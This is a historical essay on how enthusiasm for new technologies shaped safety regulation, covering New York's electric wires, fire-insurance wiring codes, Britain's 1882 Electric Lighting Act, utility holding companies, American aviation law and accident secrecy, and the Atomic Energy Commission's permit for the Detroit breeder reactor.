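By the measure used earlier for railway signals, the first law had hardly any regulatory lag. It came only four years after the lights on Broadway, before anyone had built a workable network of conduits. The delay came in carrying it out, as companies fought in court against burying their wires. Those with the most to lose were not always the glamorous ones. Jay Gould, who controlled Western Union's telegraph network, was among the businessmen who won injunctions, according to an online history of the city by the City University of New York. Brush threatened to leave the city.

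The city was also partly to blame. An anonymous writer complained in a memo in the mayor's files, quoted by the NYC Municipal Archives, that the Board was "practically giving away" franchises and that it met in a boudoir in a theatre building owned by one of its members. The lighting companies said the Board had refused to let them repair their wires. Van Brunt replied that they could have asked a court to order the permits, and that the dispute over repairs had ended by August anyway. He wrote that "human life is more sacred than the forms of legal procedure," and he thought the companies had used the Board as an excuse to avoid spending money.

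The Board had passed its resolution two days before Feeks died, just after another lineman, Charles Erdmann, was killed, so Feeks's death did not start the crackdown. The October deaths seem mainly to have made officials willing to accept more disruption. Mayor Hugh Grant said he would rather see every electric light in the city stop than be responsible for a death. On 14 October more than a thousand lights went out, leaving what a newspaper called "endless tunnels of gloom", as Jonnes (2004) recounts in *New York City's First Blackout*.

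The City Record's *Report for the Quarter and Year ending December 31, 1889* gives the official figures. The city removed 2,760 miles of electric wire that year, but only about 709 miles in the last three months, so most of the removals came before Feeks died. Much of the removed wire was dead, but the later removals affected circuits in use. By the end of the year, only 134 of the 1,316 electric street lamps under contract were still lit, and workers had relit 6,381 gas lamps in the last quarter. Over the next few years, the companies put thousands of wires underground.

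People felt both wonder and fear about electricity in these months. *Scribner's Magazine* was full of hopeful articles about it in 1889, according to a University of Houston essay. On 26 October, the magazine *Judge* published a cartoon of the wires titled "An Unrestrained Demon", which Shells and Pebbles' *Wired Fears* (2024) reproduces. The wires had several of the qualities that make people dread a hazard, since the danger was invisible and pedestrians could neither choose nor control it. A historian interviewed in a Pocket article says the fear soon passed, and that gas lighting was dangerous too. The industry kept growing, from the first central power station in the United States in 1882 to nearly 1,300 in 1893, according to *The Book of the Fair*.

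### Fire insurers wrote rules first

Indoors, the main danger was fire, and insurers had to pay for the damage. In 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurance companies, issued rules for electric wiring, before Edison had opened his first central station in the city.

Insurers could enforce such rules without a statute. They specified how installers should cover wires, keep them apart and protect circuits from overload, and sent inspectors to check the work. Owners paid lower premiums if their wiring passed and might struggle to get insurance if it failed. Builders and banks cared about insurance, so the rules affected people who had never read them. In Britain, the Phoenix Fire Office and the Society of Telegraph Engineers both published wiring rules in 1882.

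Inspectors also had to know whether a switch or a type of wire was safe in itself. Insurers sent William Merrill, an electrician from Boston, to examine the wiring at the Chicago fair. In 1894 he set up a small testing laboratory there with their support. It became Underwriters Laboratories, which published a list of approved fittings in 1898. A manufacturer could then submit a product once instead of arguing with every local inspector.

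By the mid-1890s, five sets of wiring rules were in use in the United States. Insurers, engineers, architects and electrical companies met in New York in 1896 to combine them, and sent a draft to about 1,200 people in America and Europe for comment. The result was the National Electrical Code of 1897. It had no legal force of its own, but cities adopted it as law over the following years. Officials could therefore require methods that installers and inspectors had already tried.

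Insurers moved quickly because they saw claims from many buildings and lost money on each fire. Their rules did little for linemen. A fire insurer paid nothing when a worker died on a pole, and nobody else with comparable power had to pay much either. This probably explains why New York had indoor wiring rules eight years before it dealt seriously with its overhead wires. The public was equally excited about electricity indoors and outdoors, so excitement cannot explain the difference.

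### Britain regulated an industry it barely had

Britain's first electrical boom centred on the Anglo-American Brush Electric Light Corporation, which owned the British rights to the American inventor Charles Brush's arc-lighting patents. It sold regional rights to new companies, which raised money from the public before they had many customers. Share prices peaked in the spring of 1882 and soon collapsed. As in the railway mania, investors were buying claims on future business, but the Brush companies left behind much less infrastructure because many had spent much of their capital on patent rights instead of power stations.

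Parliament passed the Electric Lighting Act in August 1882, with Joseph Chamberlain as the minister responsible. The Act let companies and local councils apply for permission to dig up streets and supply electricity. After 21 years, a council could force a company to sell. The council would pay only what the plant was worth at that date, and nothing for the company's customer base or expected profits.

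The Act also let the Board of Trade make binding safety regulations and change them later. The Board did not get comparable power over the signals and brakes of existing railways until 1889. Companies needed a council's consent to run wires above a street. Edison quoted the safety clause with approval and told Americans, "In England they handle these matters better." But Britain had far fewer electric wires than New York, so its better safety record is weak evidence that the law worked.

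Companies obtained dozens of permissions under the Act in 1883, but few built anything, and nearly all the permissions lapsed. In 1888 Parliament extended the period before compulsory purchase to 42 years, and construction picked up. Hughes, the historian who studied Brown's campaign, later argued in works including *Networks of Power* (1983) that the 1882 Act was a major reason Britain fell behind the United States and Germany.

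The time limit affected how much a station had to earn each year. Suppose a company borrowed £100,000 at 5 per cent to build a station that would be worth nothing when the council bought it. To repay the loan in 21 years, the company would need about £7,800 a year after running costs, compared with about £5,700 over 42 years. The shorter limit therefore raised the required yearly surplus by roughly a third, and most new stations lost money in their early years.

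But cheaper finance would not have helped much if customers preferred gas, which was cheap in British cities. Edison's company opened a station at Holborn Viaduct in London early in 1882, before the Act was passed. It could lay cables along the viaduct without digging up the street, and it charged about as much as gas, but it lost money and closed in 1886. Some councils also owned gasworks, so they had little reason to welcome a competitor.

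The timing of the crash weakens Hughes's case too. Brush shares began falling before the Act passed, although Parliament was already discussing the Bill that spring. Investors who had just lost money would have been wary of electric lighting under any law. The recovery after 1888 is also ambiguous evidence, because transformers had by then made it cheaper to supply large areas. The evidence suggests that the Act slowed the recovery but did not cause the slump. Comparing companies exempt from the purchase clause with similar companies subject to it would be a better test, but there were too few of either.

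Hype may also have influenced the Act, less obviously, by leading legislators to expect large profits from electricity. As mayor of Birmingham, Chamberlain had brought the city's gas supply under public ownership, and Parliament feared another private monopoly like those in gas and water. A rule that takes a business away after 21 years makes most sense if the business is going to be very profitable, but in 1882 companies had not yet found a way to make such profits.

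### The holding companies

By the 1920s American electricity companies were large and profitable, and the old promises had returned on a bigger scale. In October 1927 the *New York Times* ran the headline "The Electric Age: A New Utopia". Most states regulated electricity prices through public commissions. But investors were putting money into holding companies, which no single state could supervise because they owned shares in local power companies across many states.

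A holding company could control large assets with very little money. Suppose, as an invented example, that a power company had $100 million of assets, with $80 million paid for by bonds and non-voting shares and $20 million by voting shares. A holding company could control it by buying half the voting shares for $10 million. If the holding company raised that money by borrowing $6 million and selling $4 million of its own voting shares, anyone who bought half of those shares for $2 million could control both companies. Some groups added several more layers of holding companies.

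Borrowing at each level magnified any change in profits, as the same example shows.

| | Good year | Power company's earnings fall by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Power company's earnings | $7.0 million | $5.6 million |
| Left for voting shares, after $4.2 million owed to other investors | $2.8 million | $1.4 million |
| Holding company's half | $1.4 million | $0.7 million |
| Left for its shareholders, after $0.4 million of interest | $1.0 million | $0.3 million |

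A fall of a fifth at the bottom cuts the return at the top by 70 per cent, and this happened to real companies in the Depression. Samuel Insull, once Edison's private secretary, had built a network of utilities from Chicago, and its main holding company collapsed in April 1932. By then eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned electricity industry.

Utopian talk about electricity may have made the holding companies' shares easier to sell, but it was better founded than the Brush companies' promises because demand for power was growing. Investors lost money mainly because of debt and complicated accounts, problems they would not have discovered by taking a sensible view of electricity's future. The Federal Trade Commission began investigating the holding companies in 1928, before the crash, while share prices were still rising.

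In August 1935, Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act. It required utility holding companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, generally limited each to a single connected system, and banned the corporate structures with the most layers of holding companies. The industry fought the bill hard, and a Senate committee found that utilities had sent Congress masses of telegrams in the names of people who had never agreed to send them. Congress softened the break-up clause, which critics called the "death sentence", but left the commission enough power to break up most of the large groups by the mid-1950s.

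## Why did aviation's promoters ask to be regulated?

American aircraft makers and airlines asked for government control, which British railway directors and American utility owners fought for years. From 1921 they pressed the federal government to license pilots, inspect aircraft and set traffic rules, at a time when some Americans expected flying to transform the world.

### The winged gospel

In the 1920s, Americans called their faith in aviation "the winged gospel". The historian Joseph Corn used the phrase as the title of a 1983 book, and later summarised the main beliefs in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Winged Gospel*. One belief was that aeroplanes would end war, because no country would risk attack from the sky by starting one. In 1915, when aircraft were already killing civilians in Europe, the editor of *Flying* magazine predicted that within ten years aircraft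 would remove the national rivalries that caused wars.

People also believed that flying would make them more equal. The pilot Louise Thaden thought distinctions between the sexes would become impossible in the air once flying was common, and a few black pilots hoped for opportunities they did not have on the ground. A publisher said in 1908 that even Rockefeller had not been able to control the air. Many people also expected every family to own a plane, just as families were starting to own cars.

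After the First World War, the US government sold thousands of surplus military planes cheaply, and pilots known as barnstormers flew them from town to town, performing stunts and selling rides. *Taking Off* (McMillan Johnson, 2011), a history of American aviation policy between the wars, describes a business with no pilot licences, no inspections and little maintenance. Crashes killed pilots, passengers and sometimes spectators, and by the mid-1920s many towns had banned flying circuses. Nobody recorded how many miles barnstormers flew, so their death rate can't be calculated reliably.

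The air mail, which the Post Office took over from the army in 1918, was just as deadly for its pilots. About one in six died in 1920 alone. Of the first forty pilots the Post Office hired, only eight were alive eight years later. The service still won public confidence because the letters usually arrived, and admiring reports drew attention away from the deaths.

### What the companies wanted from Washington

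Herbert Hoover became Secretary of Commerce in March 1921 and invited manufacturers, engineers and aircraft insurers to a conference that July. In his notes for the meeting, which McMillan Johnson quotes, Hoover called for inspections and pilot licences, partly to keep civil aviation from "getting into bad repute" as a stunt. More than fifty executives and pilots petitioned the President for federal leadership.

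That December, Hoover wrote to a congressman that no other industry "favors having itself regulated by the federal government". The line is famous but exaggerated. Lee (1984), in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, notes that Hoover knew of other industries that wanted regulation, and that he probably wrote the remark off the cuff to liven up the congressman's speech.

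The companies wanted rules for several reasons. Airlines needed customers who simply wanted to travel, while barnstormers could sell tickets to people who enjoyed danger. A government certificate would distinguish airline pilots from stunt flyers, and manufacturers hoped that certificates would also drive unsafe designs off the market. According to Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, the early airlines had no liability insurance. Certificates would presumably have helped them get it, since an insurer can hardly set a fair premium for an untested pilot in an uninspected plane.

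Companies also feared that each state would write its own rules. A government research committee warned in 1921 that conflicting state laws would "greatly hamper the development of aviation". Under such laws, an airline flying from New York to San Francisco might have needed a different licence in each state it crossed.

Aviation's promoters also wanted public money. Pilots could not fly safely at night without beacons and emergency landing fields. Hoover pointed out that a railway owns its track and can keep competitors off it, whereas any rival could follow a line of beacons without paying for it. So no company would build one, and Hoover thought the government should, as it already did with lighthouses. The industry was asking for a large subsidy along with regulation, which makes its request look less selfless and easier to understand.

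### The Air Commerce Act of 1926

Congress took five years to agree. Downs lists several obstacles, including lingering suspicion over wartime aircraft contracts, objections from states' rights advocates and quarrels within the industry. Hoover also mishandled the drafting of an earlier bill and offended influential congressmen.

Two events in 1925 broke the deadlock. In February the Kelly Act allowed the Post Office to pay private airlines to carry mail, which made it hard to justify leaving those airlines unsupervised. In September the Navy airship *Shenandoah* crashed in a storm, and General Billy Mitchell, who wanted an independent air force, publicly accused the government of criminal neglect. Mitchell's allies in Congress favoured a single department for all military and civil flying, which President Calvin Coolidge thought unnecessary and expensive. To prevent this, Coolidge appointed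 a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which recommended a modest civil aviation bureau inside the Commerce Department. Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926.

The table sets the duties in the U.S. Congress' *Air Commerce Act of 1926* beside the way officials first carried them out.

| Subject | Duty of the Commerce Department | Early practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | Examine and rate them | Commercial pilots had to pass tests and prove their flying hours; private pilots at first needed no solo experience |
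| Aircraft | Register them and rate their airworthiness | Officials could demand design calculations, but could also accept reports from a manufacturer's own staff |
| Traffic | Set rules, including safe altitudes | The rules covered everyone using the airways, while only planes in interstate or foreign commerce needed licences |
| Accidents | Investigate the causes and make them public | Officials published detailed reports at first, then only statistics |
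| Promotion | "Foster air commerce" | The department built beacons and radio aids and advised towns on airports |

The Act listed promotion before regulation. One department had to both persuade people to fly and ground unfit planes. Congress later combined promotion and regulation in the same way for nuclear power.

The lawyer William MacCracken, who had helped write the Act, ran the department's new Aeronautics Branch. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* dates the first regulations to 31 December 1926 and puts the penalty for failing to apply for a licence at $500. MacCracken offered the first pilot's licence to Orville Wright. Wright declined because he no longer flew and saw no need for a licence to show that he had been the first to fly, so MacCracken took it himself.

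### Did fear of flying produce the law?

Edmund Preston, a historian at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), writes in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Government Role in Civil Aviation* that many aviation leaders wanted regulation to give the public confidence. Hoover said so repeatedly in 1925 and 1926. The evidence that the public was afraid is weaker, because it comes mostly from magazine articles and from people selling planes or promoting policies, but it is consistent. As late as 1930, *The Nation* wrote that few people would board airliners until accidents had almost disappeared.

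Fear among possible customers therefore explains quite well why companies asked for rules, but not why Congress passed them in 1926. McMillan Johnson, drawing on the FAA historian Nick Komons, finds that Congress was under no public pressure to act before 1925. People who were afraid of planes could stay on the ground, so they had little reason to ask Congress for rules. The Kelly Act and Coolidge's quarrel with Mitchell explain the timing much better.

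Some of aviation's keenest believers worked for the law, so awe did not obviously delay it either. Senator Hiram Bingham, whom Corn calls an "influential evangelist for aviation", introduced the Senate bill. Enthusiasts could want strict rules without giving up their hopes, because mass flying depended on persuading nervous people to try it. Railway directors had been in a different position, since the Liverpool and Manchester line had drawn plenty of passengers without a government safety certificate. Licensing a pilot also cost much less than installing new signals across a railway network.

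Europe had acted sooner. The Paris Convention of October 1919 required aircraft flying between member countries to have registration papers, a certificate of airworthiness and a licensed crew, and it set common traffic rules. Britain passed an Air Navigation Act in 1920 to apply the convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it. If these rules count as an available remedy, the United States lagged by about seven years.

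Hopes for aviation were apparently less extravagant in Europe than in America. Patheos' *The Winged Gospel* says that Europeans were enthusiastic but never adopted anything like the American gospel, and Airminded's *Winged gospels* says that British attitudes were very different from American ones. So the less utopian countries regulated first, as one would expect if hype delayed regulation.

But Europe differed in other ways that mattered more. Its countries were small and close together, and they had just used aircraft to bomb each other. The convention began by declaring that each country controlled the air above its territory, which had little to do with passengers' fears. European governments also soon paid much of their airlines' costs, between 50 and 95 per cent according to a 1925 study for Hoover, so officials had a direct interest in how the airlines operated. The United States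 was out of range of foreign bombers, and its lawmakers were still arguing about whether the federal government could regulate flights within a single state.

### The Lindbergh boom

Charles Lindbergh flew alone from New York to Paris in May 1927, a year after Coolidge signed the Act. Hundreds of thousands of people greeted him in New York, and investors rushed to buy aviation shares. Shares in Wright Aeronautical, which had built the engine for his plane, rose from $69 to $289 during 1928. Lindbergh became the public face of an airline, Transcontinental Air Transport, and toured the country promoting commercial flying.

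The boom did not last. Time's 1933 article *Aeronautics* reports that American factories built 2,300 commercial planes in 1930 but only 549 in 1932. There were then about 14,000 licensed pilots and half as many licensed planes. The whole stock market had crashed in 1929 and the Depression followed, so the collapse alone does not show how overpriced aviation shares had been.

Unlike Britain's railways, American aviation had its main safety rules before its investment boom. But after the boom, the department had to enforce those rules in an industry with many more shareholders and much more to lose from bad publicity.

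### Secret accident reports

The 1926 Act required the department to publish the causes of accidents. Randy Johnson (2000), in *The "Rock"*, describes how MacCracken at first released detailed findings. Pilots, manufacturers and airlines protested. The companies wanted secrecy to reassure customers, which was also why they had asked for regulation. The Aeronautics Branch then switched to half-yearly statistics that gave a percentage for each type of cause.

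In September 1929 one of Transcontinental's planes crashed in New Mexico. Sam Bratton, a senator from the state, asked for the Commerce Department's findings on the crash, but Secretary Robert Lamont offered them only in confidence. Bratton refused and took the dispute to the Senate. Lamont later admitted to a committee that the department had shown its findings to the airline, and another senator asked why it had not shown them to the families of the dead.

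After a fatal crash near Fairfax Airport in Kansas City in January 1930, airline employees destroyed the wreckage overnight and threatened newspaper photographers. A government inspector who had given permission to take the plane apart explained, "We are trying to sell aviation to the public", and said that wreckage lying around had a bad effect. The explanation is unusually direct evidence that the duty to promote flying could distort a safety official's work.

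But there was a serious argument for confidentiality. Bingham told the Senate about a crash that had baffled investigators until a friend of the dead pilot privately admitted that the two of them had been drinking. The friend would probably have kept quiet if the statement had been going to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. MacCracken added that an accident board working in public might list a cause as unknown rather than blame a dead pilot. The Attorney General also decided that publishing statistics was enough to satisfy the Act.

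Some newspapers and magazines replied that secrecy would frighten people more than the facts would. *The Commonweal* wrote, "Accidents will not hurt the flying business, more than temporarily. Mystery will." In August 1930 MacCracken's successor, Clarence Young, conceded that the department's position was "rapidly becoming untenable" and that new legislation was needed.

On 31 March 1931 an airliner lost a wing over Kansas and crashed, killing all eight people on board, including Knute Rockne, the Notre Dame football coach and one of the best-known people in the country. Within three days the department released a preliminary explanation that ice had broken a propeller. Investigators then found the propeller buried under the engine. On 8 April the department offered a new theory, that ice had disabled the instruments and the pilot had overstressed the wing while pulling out of a dive. According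 to the Rockne Society's *90 Years Later*, investigators eventually focused on a wooden spar inside the wing, where they found failed glue joints. The early mistakes gave some support to officials who had wanted time to work in private, but the later finding pointed to a weakness that passengers on similar planes had good reason to want to know about.

Randy Johnson treats the Rockne crash as the focusing event that ended the secrecy, with the press as the catalyst. The crash clearly forced the department to speak, but Young had given up on the old policy seven months earlier, and Congress did not change the law until June 1934. The amendment gave investigators the power to summon witnesses and required them to publish their findings. It also barred courts from using those findings in lawsuits. Bingham had proposed a similar compromise in 1929. Open investigation with legal protection is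 still the basis of American air safety, and people now often suggest it as a model for AI accidents.

### The $700 aeroplane

Eugene Vidal, a former army pilot and airline executive, became the government's chief aviation regulator in autumn 1933. That November he announced that the government would spend half a million dollars to develop a "poor man's airplane". The plane would be all metal, seat two or three people and cost $700, about as much as a medium-priced car and at least $300 less than any plane then on sale. Aviation Week (1933) reported that Vidal hoped to justify "at least a fraction of the bright hopes of 1929".

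Vidal had asked about 34,000 pilots, student flyers and mechanics whether a $700 plane interested them, and the response was favourable. But the survey did not show that anyone could build one for that price. American Heritage's *An Airplane In Every Garage* puts the cost of the metal alone at $360, which left $340 for the engine, instruments, labour and profit. Small manufacturers called it an "all-mental" plane. They complained that the promise would ruin sales of their existing planes, since a customer who expected a much cheaper model next year had good reason to wait.

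Time reported that the Public Works Administration, a Depression-era spending agency, had allotted the half million dollars. But the agency's lawyers insisted that a private plane was not a public work. Vidal then turned to his power to buy aircraft for government inspectors. He planned to order 25 "safety planes" from the winner of a competition, but most of the bids in August 1934 came from small firms and backyard inventors, and one was handwritten on hotel stationery. He instead ordered one prototype from each of five bidders.

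Two of the prototypes were easy to fly and resisted the spins that killed many beginners. Reporters were delighted, and one newspaper concluded that the cheap, safe "automobile of the air" was no longer a dream. But both planes were slow and responded poorly to their controls, partly because Vidal's specifications led designers to put the engine at the back. Another machine, a forerunner of the helicopter that could also drive on roads, landed in a Washington park in 1936 and drove to the Commerce Department, but it could go only 25 miles an hour on the road. When Vidal resigned in 1937, he still did not have a $700 plane.

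The promise of personal planes outlived him. In 1945 the *Saturday Evening Post* forecast between 3 million and 15 million of them after the war, and the government's lower forecast was still 400,000 to 2 million for the first decade of peace. Americans bought 33,254 in 1946. Sales halved in 1947 and again in 1948, while household appliances kept selling well. Forecasters had assumed that people who wanted a plane would buy one.

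Vidal's campaign was clearly hype from a safety regulator, but it seems to have done little direct harm to safety. Nothing in American Heritage's account suggests that he relaxed a rule to promote the cheap plane, and the search for an aircraft that was easy to fly encouraged some useful engineering. Both prototypes used a three-wheeled landing gear developed by the government engineer Fred Weick, which later became almost universal on small planes.

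### Later crashes and later laws

On 6 May 1935, while Vidal was still in charge, an airliner flying low through fog struck the ground near Atlanta, Missouri. Five of the thirteen people on board died, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. Vidal's bureau blamed the airline and its crew, but a Senate committee blamed the bureau, which maintained the radio beacons that pilots relied on. The bureau had investigated an accident that its own equipment might have helped cause. Downs says this conflict of interest is why the government eventually created an independent investigator.

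The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 moved civil aviation out of the Commerce Department into a new authority, with a separate board to investigate accidents. Cutting's death had helped discredit the old bureau, but airlines supported a new law partly because they wanted stability after President Franklin Roosevelt cancelled their mail contracts in 1934 over claims of favouritism. EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic* explains that the Act let the government decide who could enter the industry, which routes they flew and what they charged. Established airlines thus gained protection from new competitors along with stricter oversight. In 1940 Roosevelt gave accident investigation to the Civil Aeronautics Board and air traffic control to a different agency.

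By then flying was much safer. Scheduled domestic airlines had nearly 30 passenger deaths per 100 million passenger-miles in 1930, about 5 in 1935 and about 10 in 1936. By the mid-1950s the rate was below 1. The early rates varied widely because airlines carried so few people that one or two crashes could double a year's figure. Licensing and inspection probably helped to lower the rate, but so did metal aircraft, better engines and radio, and we can't tell from the totals how much each contributed.

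The rates also fit poorly with the timing of reform. Senator Cutting died in a comparatively safe year. On 30 June 1956, when flying was safer still, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed all 128 people aboard. Controllers did not keep planes apart in that airspace, so pilots had to watch for each other. Controllers had used radar since the 1940s, but the government had bought little of it for routes far from airports.

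More collisions followed, including two between airliners and military jets in the spring of 1958, and faster passenger jets were about to enter service. In August 1958 Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the FAA, and made it responsible for a single traffic system covering civil and military planes. Preston attributes the agency's creation to both the collisions and the coming of the passenger jets. This time enthusiasm for a new technology strengthened the case for regulation, because pilots would clearly have even less time to spot each other.

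The 1958 Act still required the agency to promote aviation as well as regulate it. The Civil Aeronautics Board investigated accidents until 1967, when that job passed to the new National Transportation Safety Board, which is not responsible for running the airways or promoting aviation.

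## Did atomic promises weaken early nuclear safety regulation?

Like aviation's early regulators, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote an industry and keep it safe. It also built the country's nuclear weapons. In August 1956, it let a group of power companies start building a new type of reactor about thirty miles from Detroit, although its own expert advisers had warned that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there safely. One commissioner explained that waiting might delay "a very important program". That explanation is unusually direct evidence that hope for a technology affected a safety decision, compared with Joseph Chamberlain's vague praise of railway enterprise.

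### Why reactors seemed urgent

Soon after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, politicians, scientists and journalists predicted that peaceful atomic power would be as impressive as the bomb. *Newsweek* described atomic cars and aeroplanes, and tiny generators wired to clothes to keep people cool in summer and warm in winter. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000), the physicist Alvin Weinberg told a Senate committee that atomic power could "cure as well as kill".

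Frightening accounts of atomic energy were as popular as hopeful ones. John Hersey's *Hiroshima* and a young doctor's diary of the 1946 bomb tests were both best-sellers. In *Controlling the Atom*, Mazuzan and Walker (1984) judge that hopes for atomic energy balanced the fears without overshadowing them. Both historians worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the safety work of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), but their accounts often criticise the AEC.

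For several years the promises had little practical effect. A 1946 law kept atomic technology in government hands, and the AEC used its scarce uranium mainly for weapons. The country also had no immediate need for reactors. In 1952 a presidential commission thought fossil fuels might run seriously short as early as 1975, which left more than twenty years to prepare.

The urgency came from the Cold War. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, and President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to explain the danger of nuclear war without leaving the public hopeless. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations that December, he proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other bomb material to an international agency for peaceful use. Mazuzan and Walker think Eisenhower sincerely wanted to put atomic energy to good use, but they also call the speech partly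 propaganda. They note that he privately admitted the plan would favour the United States, which had the larger stockpile.

In 1953, AEC commissioner Thomas Murray spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that if the Soviet Union won, countries short of energy would be drawn towards it. Another official called the export of American reactors an "Atomic Marshall Plan" (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986, *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*). Rivalry is a different motive from belief in an atomic utopia, but the two were connected, because winning the race would bring influence only if other countries badly wanted reactors, and in 1953 nobody had yet shown that a reactor could produce electricity at a competitive price.

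Officials also promoted nuclear power through staged events. In September 1954 Eisenhower began work on the country's first full-scale nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, by waving a neutron-emitting wand over a counter. The signal started a bulldozer 1,200 miles away.

### One agency with three jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of August 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors. It made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from it, on top of its weapons work. Some members of Congress had considered creating separate agencies, but few people understood reactors, and two agencies would have competed to hire them. Congressional staff looked at the idea again after the Detroit dispute and rejected it for much the same reason. The shortage of experts was a practical reason to keep a single agency, and it would have applied even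 if nobody had found the technology exciting.

Congress did not examine the dangers closely. The phrase "health and safety of the public" appears throughout the Act, but Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion of what it meant. Legislators left the AEC to set the standards.

Early in 1955, Willard Libby, a commissioner at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told colleagues he feared that "this great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Kenneth Nichols, the general manager, wanted the agency to interfere with companies as little as possible. The first draft of the rules for reactor fuel, some of which could be used in bombs, required companies to keep detailed accounts of the fuel and follow set procedures for guarding it. The commissioners thought this too strict, and the staff removed these requirements. Harold Price, who ran the licensing programme,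 argued that the fuel was more valuable than gold and that its users would protect it out of self-interest. Lewis Strauss, the chairman, objected that an enemy might secretly collect enough for a weapon, but the rules passed without the detailed requirements.

Libby's remark shows that a promised benefit influenced how at least one regulator thought about rules. But Eisenhower's administration favoured light regulation of private business anyway, and Nichols's warning about interfering with companies could have applied equally to Victorian railways.

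Power companies were also much less excited than the government. Strauss's 1954 phrase about electricity "too cheap to meter" described a distant hope, and executives knew that early plants would cost more to run than coal stations. The AEC therefore had to coax them into building. Walker concludes that AEC officials found it easier to assume that the safety problems would be solved than that anyone would build the reactors. So the rules were light partly because investors had too little enthusiasm, the reverse of what happened in the railway boom.

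### Imagining the worst accident

The AEC was nevertheless more careful than earlier regulators in one important way. In 1947 it set up a committee under the physicist Edward Teller to look for possible reactor accidents before they happened, whereas railway inspectors and aviation officials had learned much of what they knew from crashes.

Designers had to imagine the worst plausible accident and show how their equipment would prevent it. The committee then tried to think of something worse, and if it succeeded, it judged the designers' analysis inadequate. From 1951 each design also needed a written hazard report covering factors such as earthquakes, weather and the number of people living nearby. Teller recalled that reactor builders nicknamed the group the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". The committee's first engineer resigned after one meeting. He had told Teller that safeguards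 should be based on experience, and there was hardly any. Teller answered that ordinary trial and error was out of the question because a single error could endanger a whole city.

When private companies began to apply for licences, the AEC's staff and the committee's successor, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, both reviewed each design before the plant could run. By the measure used for railways and electricity, regulation did not lag, because this review was in place before the first private power reactor. The bomb probably helped. Officials already knew from it how much energy a nucleus could release and what radiation did to people, so they did not need an accident to persuade them that reactors were dangerous.

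They also had a selfish reason for caution, because everyone in the field believed that a bad accident could destroy the industry. But however well-intentioned they were, they lacked important facts. In 1957 the advisory committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, listed some of the unknowns, including how radiation affected the materials in a reactor and how hot metals such as uranium and aluminium reacted with water. Companies were also proposing many different designs, so the AEC could not write one detailed standard for all of them and had to judge each plant separately.

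### Permission to build, then permission to run

Under the 1954 Act, a company needed a permit to build a nuclear plant and then, once the plant was built, a licence to load fuel and operate it. The AEC's rules allowed it to grant a construction permit while some technical information was still missing, provided it had "reasonable assurance" that the company could supply the information and build the plant without undue risk to the public. In early 1956 the AEC's general manager expected all the reactors in its demonstration programme to need such conditional permits.

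This two-stage review was a sensible way to learn about new designs, since engineers could run tests during construction. No radioactive fuel entered the building until the second review, so construction could not cause a nuclear accident. But each month of building made it more expensive to refuse an operating licence. A company that had spent tens of millions of dollars would fight hard for its licence, and an agency that wanted to show progress would be reluctant to refuse it. By then, it would also be impossible to move the plant further from a city.

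### The reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group led by the utility Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, between Detroit and Toledo. Most reactors use water or another material to slow the neutrons that split uranium atoms. A fast breeder does not slow them, and it uses spare neutrons to turn a common form of uranium into plutonium, so it can make at least as much fuel as it burns. The company planned to cool the reactor with liquid sodium, which carries heat well but can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

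The AEC had run a small breeder reactor in Idaho since 1951. On 29 November 1955, scientists there let it heat up with little coolant to see how it behaved. The fuel rods bent as they warmed, which sped up the chain reaction. The scientist in charge ordered a shutdown, but the operator misunderstood and used the slow control rods instead of the fast ones. The mistake lasted about two seconds, and part of the core melted.

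On 6 June 1956, the advisory committee reported that it had found no proof that the planned Detroit reactor would be unsafe, but that it lacked the evidence to say the plant could operate at Lagoona Beach "without public hazard". It wanted experiments to show that the reactor would slow down by itself as it heated, and that melted fuel could not collect and restart the chain reaction. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist on the committee, was about 95 per cent confident that the experiments would settle these questions, but some colleagues put the odds as low as 50 per cent. Brooks worried more that the company would have no prototype to learn from. In a new technology, he wrote, surprises always occurred, and many came from "apparently trivial detail".

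Later that month, a congressman accused Strauss of letting private companies stall and doubted that the Detroit group would ever build anything. Strauss replied that the group was breaking ground on 8 August and that he would attend, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day Murray revealed the advisers' conclusions while asking Congress for more research money. The AEC refused to give the full letter to the governor of Michigan, calling it an internal document, even though Price had already given a copy to the company.

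The AEC's staff were more optimistic than the advisers, partly because the company had promised to run many of the tests they wanted. The commissioners approved the permit three to one, with Murray against. Harold Vance, the commissioner who spoke of delaying an important programme, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety. But he thought the chances of solving the problems were very good, and insisted that the word "conditional" appear in the permit.

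Vance's reasoning fits the idea that officials are more willing to accept uncertainty when they expect a large benefit, but it does not show that the AEC ignored its experts. McCullough told the other advisers afterwards that the Commission had not gone against their advice, and called the decision "temporarily a happy solution". Brooks had said that it was up to the commissioners to decide what chance of an accident to accept, given the programme's national importance.

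The permit's critics also had mixed motives. Congressman Chet Holifield, who accused Strauss of acting recklessly, had just sponsored a bill that would have made the government build six pilot reactors. Three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. One union official advised his leader that the case would help show that only the government could handle such technology. These critics wanted atomic power as much as Strauss did. Congressional impatience was one reason the AEC was eager to show results.

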